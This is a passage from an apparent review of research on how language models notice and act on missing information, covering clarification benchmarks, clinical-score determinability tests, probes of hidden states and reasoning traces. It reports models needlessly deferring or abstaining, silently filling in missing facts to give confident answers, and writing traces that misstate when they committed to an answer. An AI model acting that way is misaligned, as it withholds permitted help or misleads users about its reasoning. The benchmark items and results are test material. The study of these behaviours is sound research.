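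The tested models could phrase their questions freely in this part of the test, so a language model answered them. The researchers checked 200 of its replies by hand and found that 7% were clearly wrong, usually because it had matched a question to a related but different finding. Small differences between the tested models in this domain may therefore not mean much.

### Using the answers

In the game of 20 questions, the model has no list to choose from and makes up yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal, place, food or object. Huang and colleagues estimated how informative each question was by keeping a list of candidates and calculating how much of the remaining uncertainty the answer should remove on average. As a check, a person who didn't know the scores compared 200 pairs of questions and preferred the higher-scoring question in 76.5% of them.

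Winning depended on more than asking informative questions. In one set of games, GPT-5's questions removed an average of 20.5% of the remaining uncertainty and GPT-5-mini's removed 20.3%, but GPT-5 identified the hidden item in 54.1% of the games and GPT-5-mini in 42.3%.

Huang and colleagues tested answering separately from asking by giving different models the same finished dialogues and having each one name the hidden item. Stronger models identified it more reliably, and because the dialogues were identical, the difference had to come from how the models used them. Some of the weaker models' failures in the full game could therefore come from misusing answers they already had. In one game, the answers pointed to something like a bear, but Qwen3-4B returned to candidates already ruled out and ended with a wrong guess.

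The models made most of their progress early in these games. Broad questions, such as whether the item is alive, quickly reduced the possibilities, but the models often struggled to distinguish between the few similar candidates left. Their later questions were also less likely to have a clear yes or no answer.

### Requesting a fact in the model's own words

*MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, July 2026) tested a similar separation between asking and solving, using harder mathematics and one missing fact. It has 2,310 generated problems of 22 kinds, including probability, electrical circuits and systems of equations. For example, suppose each term of a sequence is the sum of the two before it, and the solver has to find a(5) knowing that the first term, a(0), is 2 but not knowing a(1). If a(1) is *x*, then a(5) is 6 + 5*x*, so the solver needs to learn *x* to give a number.

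The solver writes its request in ordinary language to an information holder, a second language model that has only the missing fact. If the request matches that fact, the holder quotes it. Otherwise, it declines with a fixed message that reveals nothing. For example, the holder would answer "What is a(1)?" but not "Can you help me with this sequence?" In a system of equations with one missing coefficient, the request has to name that coefficient. The solver can make three, six or nine requests, depending on the difficulty of the problem.

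Because each problem needs exactly one fact, an ideal solver makes one successful request and then answers. Al Bateh and Saab record whether the first request succeeded and the share of all requests that succeeded, called the hit rate. A solver that gets the fact on its fourth attempt has a hit rate of 25% for that problem. They also sort the outcomes into three groups, in the last three columns of the table. All figures are percentages of problems, for prompts without worked examples.

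| Solver | First request succeeded | Never got the fact | Got the fact, wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 65.2 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.3 | 20.0 | 11.1 | 68.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.7 | 23.1 | 26.6 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.5 | 12.6 | 38.5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3 | 21.3 | 54.0 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9 | 39.3 | 57.4 | 3.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first at obtaining the missing fact but fourth at solving the problems. Once it had the fact, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 90.8% for Gemma 4. GPT-4o-mini obtained the fact about as often as GPT-5.1, but it needed more requests and then solved far fewer problems.

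At least one of the 22 kinds of problem may have a marking error. In this kind, the model must find a number from its remainders after division by several others, which is a standard exercise. GPT-5.1, Gemma 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini obtained the missing fact every time, but all their answers were marked wrong. These 60 problems make up 2.6% of the test, so they have little effect on overall accuracy, but they account for about a third of the cases in which Gemma 4 had the fact and was still marked wrong.

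The information holder can also make a sensible request look like a failure. QuestBench accepts any question that would settle the answer, but the holder in MIRA-Math accepts only requests for the specific fact it was given. In Maya's problem, a holder given the price of one notebook would decline a request for the total bill, although either figure would be enough to work out her change. The holder is GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, which may sometimes misjudge whether a request matches. In two kinds of problem, GPT-5.1 obtained the fact at most 5% of the time and used up nearly all its requests. Its questions may have been bad, but the success rates alone can't rule out that the holder rejected reasonable ones.

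Adding four worked examples to the prompt changed overall accuracy by no more than three percentage points for most solvers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 49% to 32.8%. Even when overall accuracy changed little, results on particular kinds of problem could change a lot. The examples raised the success rate of GPT-5.1's first request from 13% to 100% on one kind of problem with linear equations, but lowered it from 88% to 22% on another. Al Bateh and Saab suggest that solvers may copy the form of the example requests instead of working out what the problem lacks.

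## Tests where a missing value may not matter

In MT-InfoSeek, GPT-5 usually kept asking questions after it had enough information to answer. Even a model's first question can be unnecessary if the missing value couldn't change the answer. For example, if Maya's $50 is enough for any notebook in the shop, asking for the price would be a needless deferral. So would declining to answer or listing cases that all lead to the same answer.

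### Determinability in clinical scores

Doctors use the CHADS₂ score to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older add one point each, and an earlier stroke adds two. A total of two or more means high risk.

Suppose a patient's notes show that she is 80 and has heart failure, but the other three items are missing. She already has 2 points, which puts her at high risk, and no item subtracts points. Her total could be anything from 2 to 6, but the decision is the same. Another patient has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and his age and stroke history are missing. His total could be anything from 1 to 4, so the missing items could change the decision.

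*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, February 2026) has 94 test cases based on 16 clinical scores. It calls a decision determinable if the lowest and highest possible totals fall on the same side of the threshold. The description is complete in 32 cases. In another 30 it lacks some items but the decision is still determinable, and in the other 32 the missing items could change the decision. The incomplete descriptions omit items without a placeholder to mark the gap.

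Eight models had to say whether each patient met a criterion, did not meet it, or could not be classified. The researchers tested each model only on the scores it had first explained correctly. With complete descriptions, every model was right at least 93% of the time. The table shows the error rates for incomplete descriptions, with a plain prompt and with one that told the model to think step by step and to answer only if it was very confident. The second prompt also claimed that its writer would go to prison for any mistakes.

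| Model | Premature judgement, plain prompt | Premature judgement, with warning | Error on determinable case, plain prompt | Error on determinable case, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 43% | 15% | 15% |
| o3-pro | 66% | 53% | 3% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 30% | 18% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 23% | 7% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 14% | 19% | 38% |
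| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 57% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 31% | 20% | 28% |

A premature judgement is a definite answer given when the missing items could change the decision. The last two columns give only an upper limit on needless abstention, because they also count wrong definite answers. Each model was tested on between 21 and 32 cases of each kind, so a difference of a few points may come from a single case.

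Watanabe and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reducing premature judgements inevitably increases needless abstention. Across all eight models, prompting only for step-by-step thinking cut premature judgements from 126 to 102 out of 226, and errors on determinable cases also fell, from 24 to 21 out of 214. Adding the warning cut premature judgements further, to 82, but raised errors on determinable cases to 29. More careful reasoning can therefore reduce both kinds of error, while general caution tends to reduce one and increase the other.

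With the step-by-step prompt, the models made 125 errors, and in 102 of them they filled in a missing item. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro had to decide whether a patient's pancreatitis was severe, which requires 3 points on an eight-item score. The four known items scored zero. The model noted that at least three of the four missing blood tests would have to be abnormal for the case to be severe, and concluded that it wasn't. That may well be more likely, but the notes don't rule out a severe case. Because the model mentioned the missing tests, a doctor reading the whole reply could at least see the risk.

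In another 18 errors, the model treated the missing value itself as a reason to abstain or to choose the more serious conclusion. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to judge whether a newborn's condition was normal on the Apgar score, which requires at least 7 points. The four known items already added up to 7, and the missing one, muscle tone, couldn't lower the total. The model scored all four known items, then answered that it couldn't determine the total. That was true, but it didn't need the exact total to judge that the baby's condition was normal.

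### Mistaking more information for enough

In ClinDet-Bench, the researchers made the incomplete cases by removing more and more details from complete ones, so the undeterminable cases also tend to have the least information. A model could therefore do fairly well by judging how detailed a description looked. The same research group later pointed out this weakness.

*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models can tell when missing items matter, using 120 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair lacked the same number of items, but only one had an answer that could be determined without them, and the model had to say which. Random guessing would be wrong on half the pairs. With reasoning turned off, five models were wrong on 34% to 43% of pairs. With reasoning at the highest setting tested, they were wrong on 2% to 20%, and GPT-5.5 missed only two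 pairs.

The researchers then added one relevant fact to the undeterminable case that still left it undeterminable. For example, they could add that the man with high blood pressure is 68. His total could still be anything from 1 to 3, so his stroke history still matters. Even with reasoning on, the added fact raised Claude Opus 4.5's error rate from 12.5% to 23.3%. An irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about a relative's arthritis, didn't have this effect. With reasoning off, the irrelevant sentence made models less likely to call the case determinable.

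The models were therefore responding partly to how many relevant facts they had. In a clinic, this bias could lead a model to stop testing too early when a patient's file is detailed and to order needless tests when the file is short. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning on, the extra fact raised errors only from 1.7% to 5%, a difference of too few cases to show a bias. The prompts named each score without giving its rules, so some errors may come from misremembered rules.

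### When a missing record means "no"

Sometimes a missing record answers the question. Suppose a traveller asks whether there is a 7:15 flight to Oslo on Monday, and the timetable doesn't list one. The answer is no if the timetable includes every scheduled flight, but unknown if it covers only popular routes. Both kinds of timetable could list exactly the same flights, so the listings alone don't settle which answer is right.

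In computer science, anything that a source doesn't state or imply is unknown under the open-world rule and false under the closed-world rule. The local closed-world rule treats it as false only for the kinds of fact that the source covers completely. For example, an airport's website might list every scheduled flight but only some of the delays. If it doesn't list a 7:15 to Oslo, there isn't one, but if it shows no delay for the 8:00 to Bergen, that flight could still be late.

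*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether models follow the open-world, closed-world or local rule when the prompt states which one applies. In one scenario, software may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed its tests but doesn't mention approval. The claim that it may go live is unknown under the open-world rule and false under the closed-world rule. Under the local rule, the claim is false if the prompt lists permission to go live among the kinds of fact to be treated as complete, and unknown otherwise.

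The benchmark, published in November 2026, has 320 scenarios. Each has three versions that differ only in the rule, which makes 960 questions. In 192 scenarios, the correct answer depends on the rule. In the other 128, the answer is in the record or can be inferred from it, so the rule makes no difference. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs.

| Model | Overall accuracy | All three versions right, where the rule matters | Correctly answered "false" under the local rule | Asked when it should have refused |
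|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18 | 18.23 | 4.51 | 45.60 |
| Mistral Small | 80.38 | 27.60 | 31.60 | 39.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31 | 68.75 | 49.65 | 21.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61 | 77.43 | 62.15 | 21.76 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59 | 78.47 | 56.95 | 23.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86 | 99.31 | 99.65 | 0.00 |

Some models handled the rules worse than their overall accuracy suggests. A program that ignored the stated rule and always treated a missing fact as unknown would correctly answer all 384 questions in the 128 unaffected scenarios, plus another 192 open-world questions and 96 local ones. Its overall accuracy would be 70%, yet it would never get all three versions right in a scenario where the rule matters. Llama 4 Scout's overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 71.18%.

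Most of the errors were on local-rule questions. Mistral Medium made about 42 errors in each run, and about 41 of them were needless deferrals on local-rule questions where the source was complete and the answer was "false". The models also deferred needlessly when they had to act. The last column shows results from a version in which the model could approve a request, refuse it or ask for more information. When the record already ruled the request out, four of the six models asked for more information in 21% to 39% of cases, and Llama 4 Scout did so in nearly half.

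Some models also made the opposite error when the evidence came from two sources, one complete for certain kinds of fact and the other partial. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a fact's absence from the partial source as proof in about 30% of the relevant cases, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never did.

ClosureBench uses short scenarios generated from templates to measure how well models follow a stated rule. Outside such tests, users rarely say which kinds of fact a document covers completely, so a model has to infer this from the document.

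### Judging whether a source is complete

In August 2026, Min, Edemacu and colleagues tested that ability in *When Absence Is Evidence*. In one example, a model sees three paper titles from an invented conference and has to say whether the conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. None of the three contains that phrase. The answer is no if the titles come from the conference's "master index", but unknown if they come from its "highlights digest".

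The main test has 2,500 such pairs. In half, the second source is partial, like the digest. In the other half, it is complete but too narrow, such as an index of main-track papers when the question is about every track. Min and colleagues tried seven prompts on three fairly small models. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a model got both versions right.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 12B |
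|---|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 42.8 | 47.6 | 23.2 |
| Rule explained | 60.0 | 67.1 | 50.5 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 68.1 | 79.8 | 70.9 |
| Rule, with "unknown" as the default if unsure | 56.6 | 66.2 | 62.3 |
| Rule, with a second look at the answer | 49.4 | 70.4 | 46.6 |
| Forced statement of scope | 66.1 | 75.8 | 42.6 |
| Forced statement of scope, with reasoning | 71.9 | 75.9 | 58.3 |

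The instruction to default to "unknown" had much the same effect as the warning in ClinDet-Bench. It cut Qwen's unfounded "no" answers from 26.9% to 13% but raised its needless "unknown" answers from 13.2% to 30.6%, so Qwen got fewer pairs right. The same instruction helped Gemma because it had been answering "no" far too often.

The forced statement of scope required the model to write down what the question covered, what the evidence covered and whether the evidence was complete for the question. A program then turned the last item into an answer. This helped Qwen and Haiku compared with the prompt that explained the rule, but it made Gemma worse, raising its unfounded "no" answers from 44.6% to 55.6%. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of stating the scope, because the forced-statement prompt also replaced the general rule with its own instructions.

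When the forced statement led to a wrong answer, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence (45% to 72% of cases, depending on the model). Writing down the scope doesn't help a model that describes a digest as complete. The models had the most difficulty when only the source's name indicated whether it was complete. In those cases, with the forced statement, they correctly judged 87% to 100% of the complete sources but only 0% to 19% of the partial ones. The researchers set the correct answers by design instead of asking readers, and some people might disagree about whether, say, an "activity feed" is partial.

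The same weakness appeared with real conference proceedings. Using the forced statement, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" every time it saw the complete index for only one of the two collections in the question, but just 12% of the time when it saw an incomplete list of titles from both.

### Why tests need both kinds of question

A test that contains only unanswerable questions can make a large improvement look like a decline, as Qwen's results on the same proceedings show. With the prompt that explained the rule, Qwen was right every time the evidence was incomplete and wrong every time it was complete, because it never answered "no" when that was justified. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen's accuracy rose from 0% to 88.7% on the complete cases but fell from 100% to 66.5% on the incomplete ones, which are the only cases such a test would include.

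Every problem in the Missing-Premise Benchmark lacks some information, so a model that always asked for more would get full marks, even if it did the same with complete problems.

A test made only of complete questions doesn't show how a model handles missing facts. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested AI systems on claims for benefits. When the files were complete, four of them correctly decided 75% to 91% of eligible claims and 90% to 96% of ineligible ones. When critical facts were missing, almost all the models tested scored below 35%.

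Mixing the two kinds of question helps, but a model that always gives the same answer can still score 50% on an even mix. Scoring by pairs is stricter because a model has to change its answer when the relevant detail changes. A model that always answers "unknown" gets no pairs right, and one that picks "no" or "unknown" at random with equal probability gets a quarter right on average. With no rule given, Gemma got 23.2% of pairs right, which is no better than chance, although its average accuracy on the two kinds of question was 61.5%.

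Even a paired score weights the two errors equally, though often one is worse than the other. *CLARA* (2026) describes a system that decides when to ask for clarification about questions put to cancer-genomics data. In a test with loosely worded questions, it always asked when the clarification would change the result, but it also asked needlessly on 13 questions. A machine-learning alternative had much higher accuracy and interrupted far less, but it missed one question where it needed to ask. A researcher exploring data might prefer the first system, while someone with hundreds of routine questions might start ignoring its requests. Reporting the two error rates separately lets each user weigh them.

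## Whether models notice a gap they do not mention

When a model tells Maya that her change is "$14" although the price was absent, it may have missed the gap or noticed it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Developers need to improve detection if models miss gaps, but a sentence inviting questions might be enough if models notice them and answer regardless.

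To test whether models notice a gap, researchers have asked them about it directly, examined their internal activity, measured how much their answers vary when a question is repeated, and read their reasoning traces. Most of this work uses ambiguous questions, altered mathematics problems or missing passages, and almost none uses named placeholders.

### Asking the model directly

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared what models say about a question with what they do when they have to answer it. It used 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, 575 of which people had marked as having more than one reading. Some of these ambiguities resemble a missing premise, such as the unstated year in "Who was the president?", while others do not, such as a name that several people share.

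In one test, ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. Nine of them flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, while GPT-4 flagged 15%. In the other test, the models responded to the questions instead of judging them. They typically answered more than 95% of the questions and asked for clarification on no more than 4.9% of the ambiguous ones. The table shows percentages for six of the models, where "flagged" means that the model called the question ambiguous when asked to judge it.

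| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked, with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The models' recognition of ambiguity looks much weaker when compared with their rates for clear questions. Qwen2.5-14B flagged nearly 70% of the ambiguous questions but almost as many of the clear ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated the two groups best, with a difference of only 24 percentage points. Several of these models can hardly be said to know when a question is ambiguous. The same doubt applies to the models that Huang and colleagues tested, which called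 only 0.6% of incomplete logic problems complete.

For the last column, the prompt also included Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question. With these passages, most models asked even less often. GPT-4o also flagged fewer of the ambiguous questions, 62.4% with the passages compared with 80.3% without them. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a cue that the question has an answer, instead of checking whether the passages support several answers.

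The exact clarification rates are uncertain because the language model that classified the replies was inconsistent. By its labels, GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, refused none and asked for clarification on 0.3%, yet only 91.7% of the replies were answers without a refusal or a question. The 99.5% and 91.7% figures should nearly match. The difference between them is larger than any clarification rate in the table, though asking was clearly rare.

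Asking a model "Is this ambiguous?" can show that it is able to judge a question when someone raises the issue, but not that it made that judgement while answering, because the wording suggests the possibility. The other prompt had the opposite effect because it asked for an answer. The models are also old by now, with none newer than 2025.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model turns its prompt into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which it updates layer by layer before producing each word. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a problem lacks a premise. Because the probe uses the hidden states directly, its prediction doesn't depend on what the model writes.

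In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of six open-weight models. Each probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen unanswerable question higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

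A probe trained on one of two collections of mathematics problems, SUM and UMWP, reached an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.97 on the other, in both directions and for all six models. Obvious differences in vocabulary don't explain this result. SUM pairs each unanswerable problem with an almost identical answerable one, and a classifier based only on which words appeared scored 0.24 on it, worse than guessing. The hidden states therefore contain information that distinguishes many incomplete problems from complete ones before the reply begins.

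The signal did not generalize to all missing information, though. The researchers also built 423 conversations in which a user reveals the requirements of a task one message at a time. Probes trained on single questions mostly failed to detect when the user had said enough. In 74% to 98% of the conversations, they classified the information as sufficient too early, usually by one or two messages. Probes trained on these conversations reached an AUROC of about 0.93, but a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages reached 0.91.

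*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) shows how easily a test can exaggerate what a probe has found. On SelfAware, a collection that includes many philosophical and speculative questions, probes on five models separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier that used only the questions' words scored 0.87, because the unanswerable questions covered different topics. On CREPE, a set of real questions from one internet forum, some of which rest on a false assumption, the probes scored only 0.69 to 0.73, and the word-only classifier scored 0.59. CREPE tests for false assumptions rather than missing values, but differences in vocabulary can inflate probe scores in either case.

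#### Acting on the signal

If models already carry a usable signal that information is missing, software could read it and make the model ask. Kamiński and colleagues tested such a gate on four of the models. Whenever the probe estimated a chance above 50% that information was missing, the model had to ask a question instead of answering. A simulated user replied with one of the requirements not yet revealed. The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended with a correct result.

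| What decided when to ask | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the plain model) | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| The probe | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| The true labels | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Chance, at the same rate as the probe | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Whether the user had anything left to say | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |

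Between 74% and 88% of the probe's interventions came when information really was missing, far more than expected by chance. But the gate clearly helped only Granite and Gemma. It made Qwen worse and had no clear effect on Ministral. For Qwen and Granite, the gate did less well than simply having the model restate everything the user had said and then give its final answer.

Better detection would have made little difference. Even a gate that used the true labels beat the probe by at most eight percentage points, and for Qwen it was still worse than using no gate. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining problem lies in how models use a clarification once they have it.

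The test's design also limits how much the gate could help. The plain model often answered too early, but the user still revealed the other requirements, and the model could then revise its answer. Someone who sends Maya's question once and reads the reply gives the model no chance to revise. In the last row of the table, asking until the user had nothing to add gave the best result of any gate for all four models, so part of the shortfall may come from asking too little rather than from misusing the answers. Only a simulation can use that rule, because it requires knowing how much the user has left to say.

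On single questions, the gate made the model abstain instead of ask, and raised the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 percentage points. A one-line instruction to abstain when appropriate outperformed the gate by another five to nine points. These models could therefore act on many of the gaps without a probe, as long as they were prompted to.

#### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

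A successful probe shows that researchers can extract information from a hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the hidden state and seeing whether the reply changes. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) did this in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, using two models that answered questions about short passages. They averaged the hidden states for unanswerable questions, subtracted the average for answerable ones, and treated the difference as a direction. Adding enough of it to the hidden states made the models abstain in 96% of cases. Removing it pushed them to answer even when the passage lacked the information.

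This is better evidence of a causal role than a probe alone provides. However, the researchers tried many candidate directions and kept the one that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable", so it might represent a tendency to abstain as much as a recognition that something is missing. The direction also separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, even in datasets that were not used to choose it, which suggests that abstaining and recognizing a gap are at least closely connected in these models.

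### Repeating the same question

In multiple imputation, statisticians fill each gap in their data with several plausible values, run the analysis once for each, and look at how much the results vary. A wide spread means that the missing data matter. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) applies this idea to language models. A model that answers an incomplete question has in effect filled in the missing part, so if it is asked the same question many times, its answers should vary more as more information is removed.

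There are two simple ways to summarize the answers. Confidence, in this study, is the share of replies that give the most common answer. It has nothing to do with how sure the model sounds. Entropy measures how widely the replies are spread, and is calculated as

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of replies giving each answer. Suppose a model answers Maya's question ten times without a price. If it says "$14" five times and "$26" five times, confidence is 0.5 and entropy is 0.69. If it says "$14" five times and gives five other amounts once each, confidence is still 0.5, but entropy rises to 1.50. Entropy registers the extra disagreement and confidence does not.

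van Buuren tested gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 400 questions from SQuAD, a collection in which each question comes with a passage containing the answer. The model answered each question ten times with the full passage, with part of it, and with none. Three patterns appeared among the questions it could answer with the passage. The table illustrates them with questions about Super Bowl 50, an American football championship game.

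| Pattern | Question | Answers without the passage | Share of the 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Which team represented the AFC? | Denver Broncos (correct) every time | 13.5% |
| Biased | What does AFC stand for? | Almost always Asian Football Confederation | 10.2% |
| Uncertain | What was the theme of the game? | Various, including "Legacy Game" and "Celebration of Champions" | 43.8% |

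The remaining third of the questions fitted none of the patterns. In the passage, AFC means American Football Conference. Without the passage, the model almost always gave the same different organisation with those initials. A person who asked the question ten times could easily mistake this consistency for knowledge.

Van Buuren selected 148 questions for which the passage made a large difference. Without any passage, accuracy on these fell to 0.05, but confidence, the share of replies that gave the most common answer, was still 0.52. Entropy rose as the passage shrank, as a measure of missing information should. Part of that result follows from the selection, because van Buuren included only questions that had high entropy without the passage. The comparison across all 400 questions is fairer, and it showed a modest advantage for entropy. When the model saw half of each passage, entropy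 accounted for 24.3% of the variation in accuracy and confidence for 18.6%.

The biased pattern matters most for silent assumptions, but entropy does not detect it. If a model assumes every time that a notebook costs $3, its ten replies agree and entropy is zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, a model was wrong on nearly half of the questions it always answered the same way. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that standard uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the model got wrong, because the model settled on one reading of the ambiguous ones.

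A wide spread is hard to interpret too. The theme of Super Bowl 50 is a matter of record, so gpt-4o-mini's varied answers to that question reflect missing knowledge rather than a gap in the question. "What does AFC stand for?" does depend on missing context, yet the model answered it consistently. Repeated sampling also doesn't show whether the model detected a gap within a single reply, because each of the ten answers could be a plain statement of fact, with doubt visible only when someone compares them.

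### What reasoning traces show

Sometimes a model writes that it has noticed the gap. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for prompts that make models write far too much. Given an unreadable string of characters, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 wrote after a few hundred tokens that the user hadn't asked a specific question and that it "should ask for clarification". It then reasoned that the user might expect an answer anyway, and continued its analysis for another 19,498 tokens until it reached the limit. In another case, Qwen3.5-9B drafted a good request for clarification, declared it final, and kept redrafting it until it also reached the limit.

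These examples show that a model can write down the right response and still fail to give it. The researchers chose them by hand from a search for extreme behaviour, so the examples don't show how often this happens. It is also unclear whether a model given a flood of meaningless characters behaves like one that lacks a single price.

More ordinary problems produce milder versions of the same behaviour. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, marked the sentences in which reasoning models discussed missing information. The models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of the trace, which agrees with the early doubts that Fan and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1's traces. The rest of the trace often added nothing useful. But the prompt had warned the models that information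 might be missing, so this doesn't show that they would look for a gap unprompted.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, interrupted five reasoning models partway through their traces. In one problem, which comes close to using a named placeholder, the models had to evaluate [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without a definition of ⊗. In one reply, the model wrote that it couldn't compute the expression without a definition. In another, it wrote that the problem might lack information, then considered whether the operation was associative, and never reached a conclusion.

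When the researchers stopped traces like the second one and demanded an answer, the models correctly answered "I don't know" at one of the stopping points on more than half of the problems. The models could usually also explain what was wrong, but this is weaker evidence that they had already noticed the gap. The prompt asked them to explain why the question was unanswerable, so they could have started looking for a flaw only then.

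In the traces that ended in failure, the models said "I don't know" at fewer of the stopping points than in the traces that ended in a correct abstention, and they gave those replies a lower probability. The failures therefore look more like weak or unstable recognition of the gap than settled knowledge that the models did not mention, although the study's title implies that they err "knowingly".

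A correct abstention does not guarantee that the model found the gap. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, a 2026 study of long chains of logical deduction, removed a fact that a proof needed and asked whether the conclusion could still be proved. GPT-5.5 correctly said no in 84 cases, but the published summaries of its reasoning named the missing fact in only 34 of them. In 21 others, the supposedly missing fact given in the summary could be proved. Summaries leave things out, so the model may have identified the missing fact in more than 34 cases.

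A trace may also fail to show when the model settled on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared nine models' hidden states with their written reasoning and found that the answer often formed at a different point than the writing suggested. In the most common mismatch, the model had already committed to an answer but kept writing as if it were still working. A model that writes about several possible prices for Maya's notebooks could therefore have already settled on $14.

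### Why detection rarely leads to a question

The findings are consistent with each other if detection is a matter of degree and, under most prompts, a model needs strong evidence that something is wrong before it interrupts its answer to mention a gap. It needs less evidence when asked directly, since it only has to say which description fits better.

The false alarms in Su and Cardie's results show why it might be reasonable for a model to ask only when it is confident that a question is ambiguous. Suppose one question in ten is ambiguous, and GPT-4o asks for clarification whenever it would call a question ambiguous. Out of 100 questions, it would ask about eight of the ten ambiguous ones and about 56 of the 90 clear ones. Only one request in eight would be justified, and most users would soon be annoyed. But this can't explain why GPT-4o almost never asked, since it could have asked only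 about the most obviously ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards direct answers, which is plausible, though they didn't test it.

If the main obstacle is a high bar for mentioning a gap, lowering it should help, and it often does. The one-line instruction in Kamiński and colleagues' tests helped, and the prompt in CRITIC-math roughly doubled the rate of questions. A model's internal signs of a gap can also be used without changing the prompt. When Liu and colleagues monitored hidden states during reasoning and intervened to encourage abstention, one small model's abstention rate on unanswerable problems rose from 16.9% to 60.9%. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one percentage point.

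Other gaps seem to go undetected, or nearly so. In Wen and colleagues' study of research agents, the most common response to an incomplete request was to proceed with no sign of having recognised the problem. That classification relied on what the agents wrote, so some may have registered the problem internally without mentioning it. But asking models directly about Wagner's forum questions didn't help much. Qwen2.5-7B gave questions with sound assumptions an average soundness score of 0.93, and those with false assumptions 0.84. When a prompt told a model to check assumptions before answering, it disputed sound and false ones alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%.

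On those questions, the probes did better than the models' own judgements, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 compared with 0.43 to 0.67 for direct checks. When Wagner gave the instruction to check assumptions only on questions where the probe indicated a problem, the share of challenges that were justified tripled. The hidden states therefore held information about the false assumptions that the models didn't use in their answers and couldn't fully report when asked.

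## Training models to ask, answer conditionally or decline

Su and Cardie blamed training for models' habit of answering ambiguous questions directly, but they didn't test that explanation. Researchers can test it by training copies of one model on the same problems and changing only what earns a reward. Any consistent difference in how the copies respond to a missing premise should then come from the reward. Several studies come close to this design, all with open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters or fewer.

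### What answer-only training takes away

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer scored 1 point and anything else scored 0. Every problem was complete, so declining always scored 0. Before and after training, the researchers tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the word problems in UMWP before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets, a loss the researchers call the hallucination tax, and nine of the twelve final refusal rates were 2% or lower.

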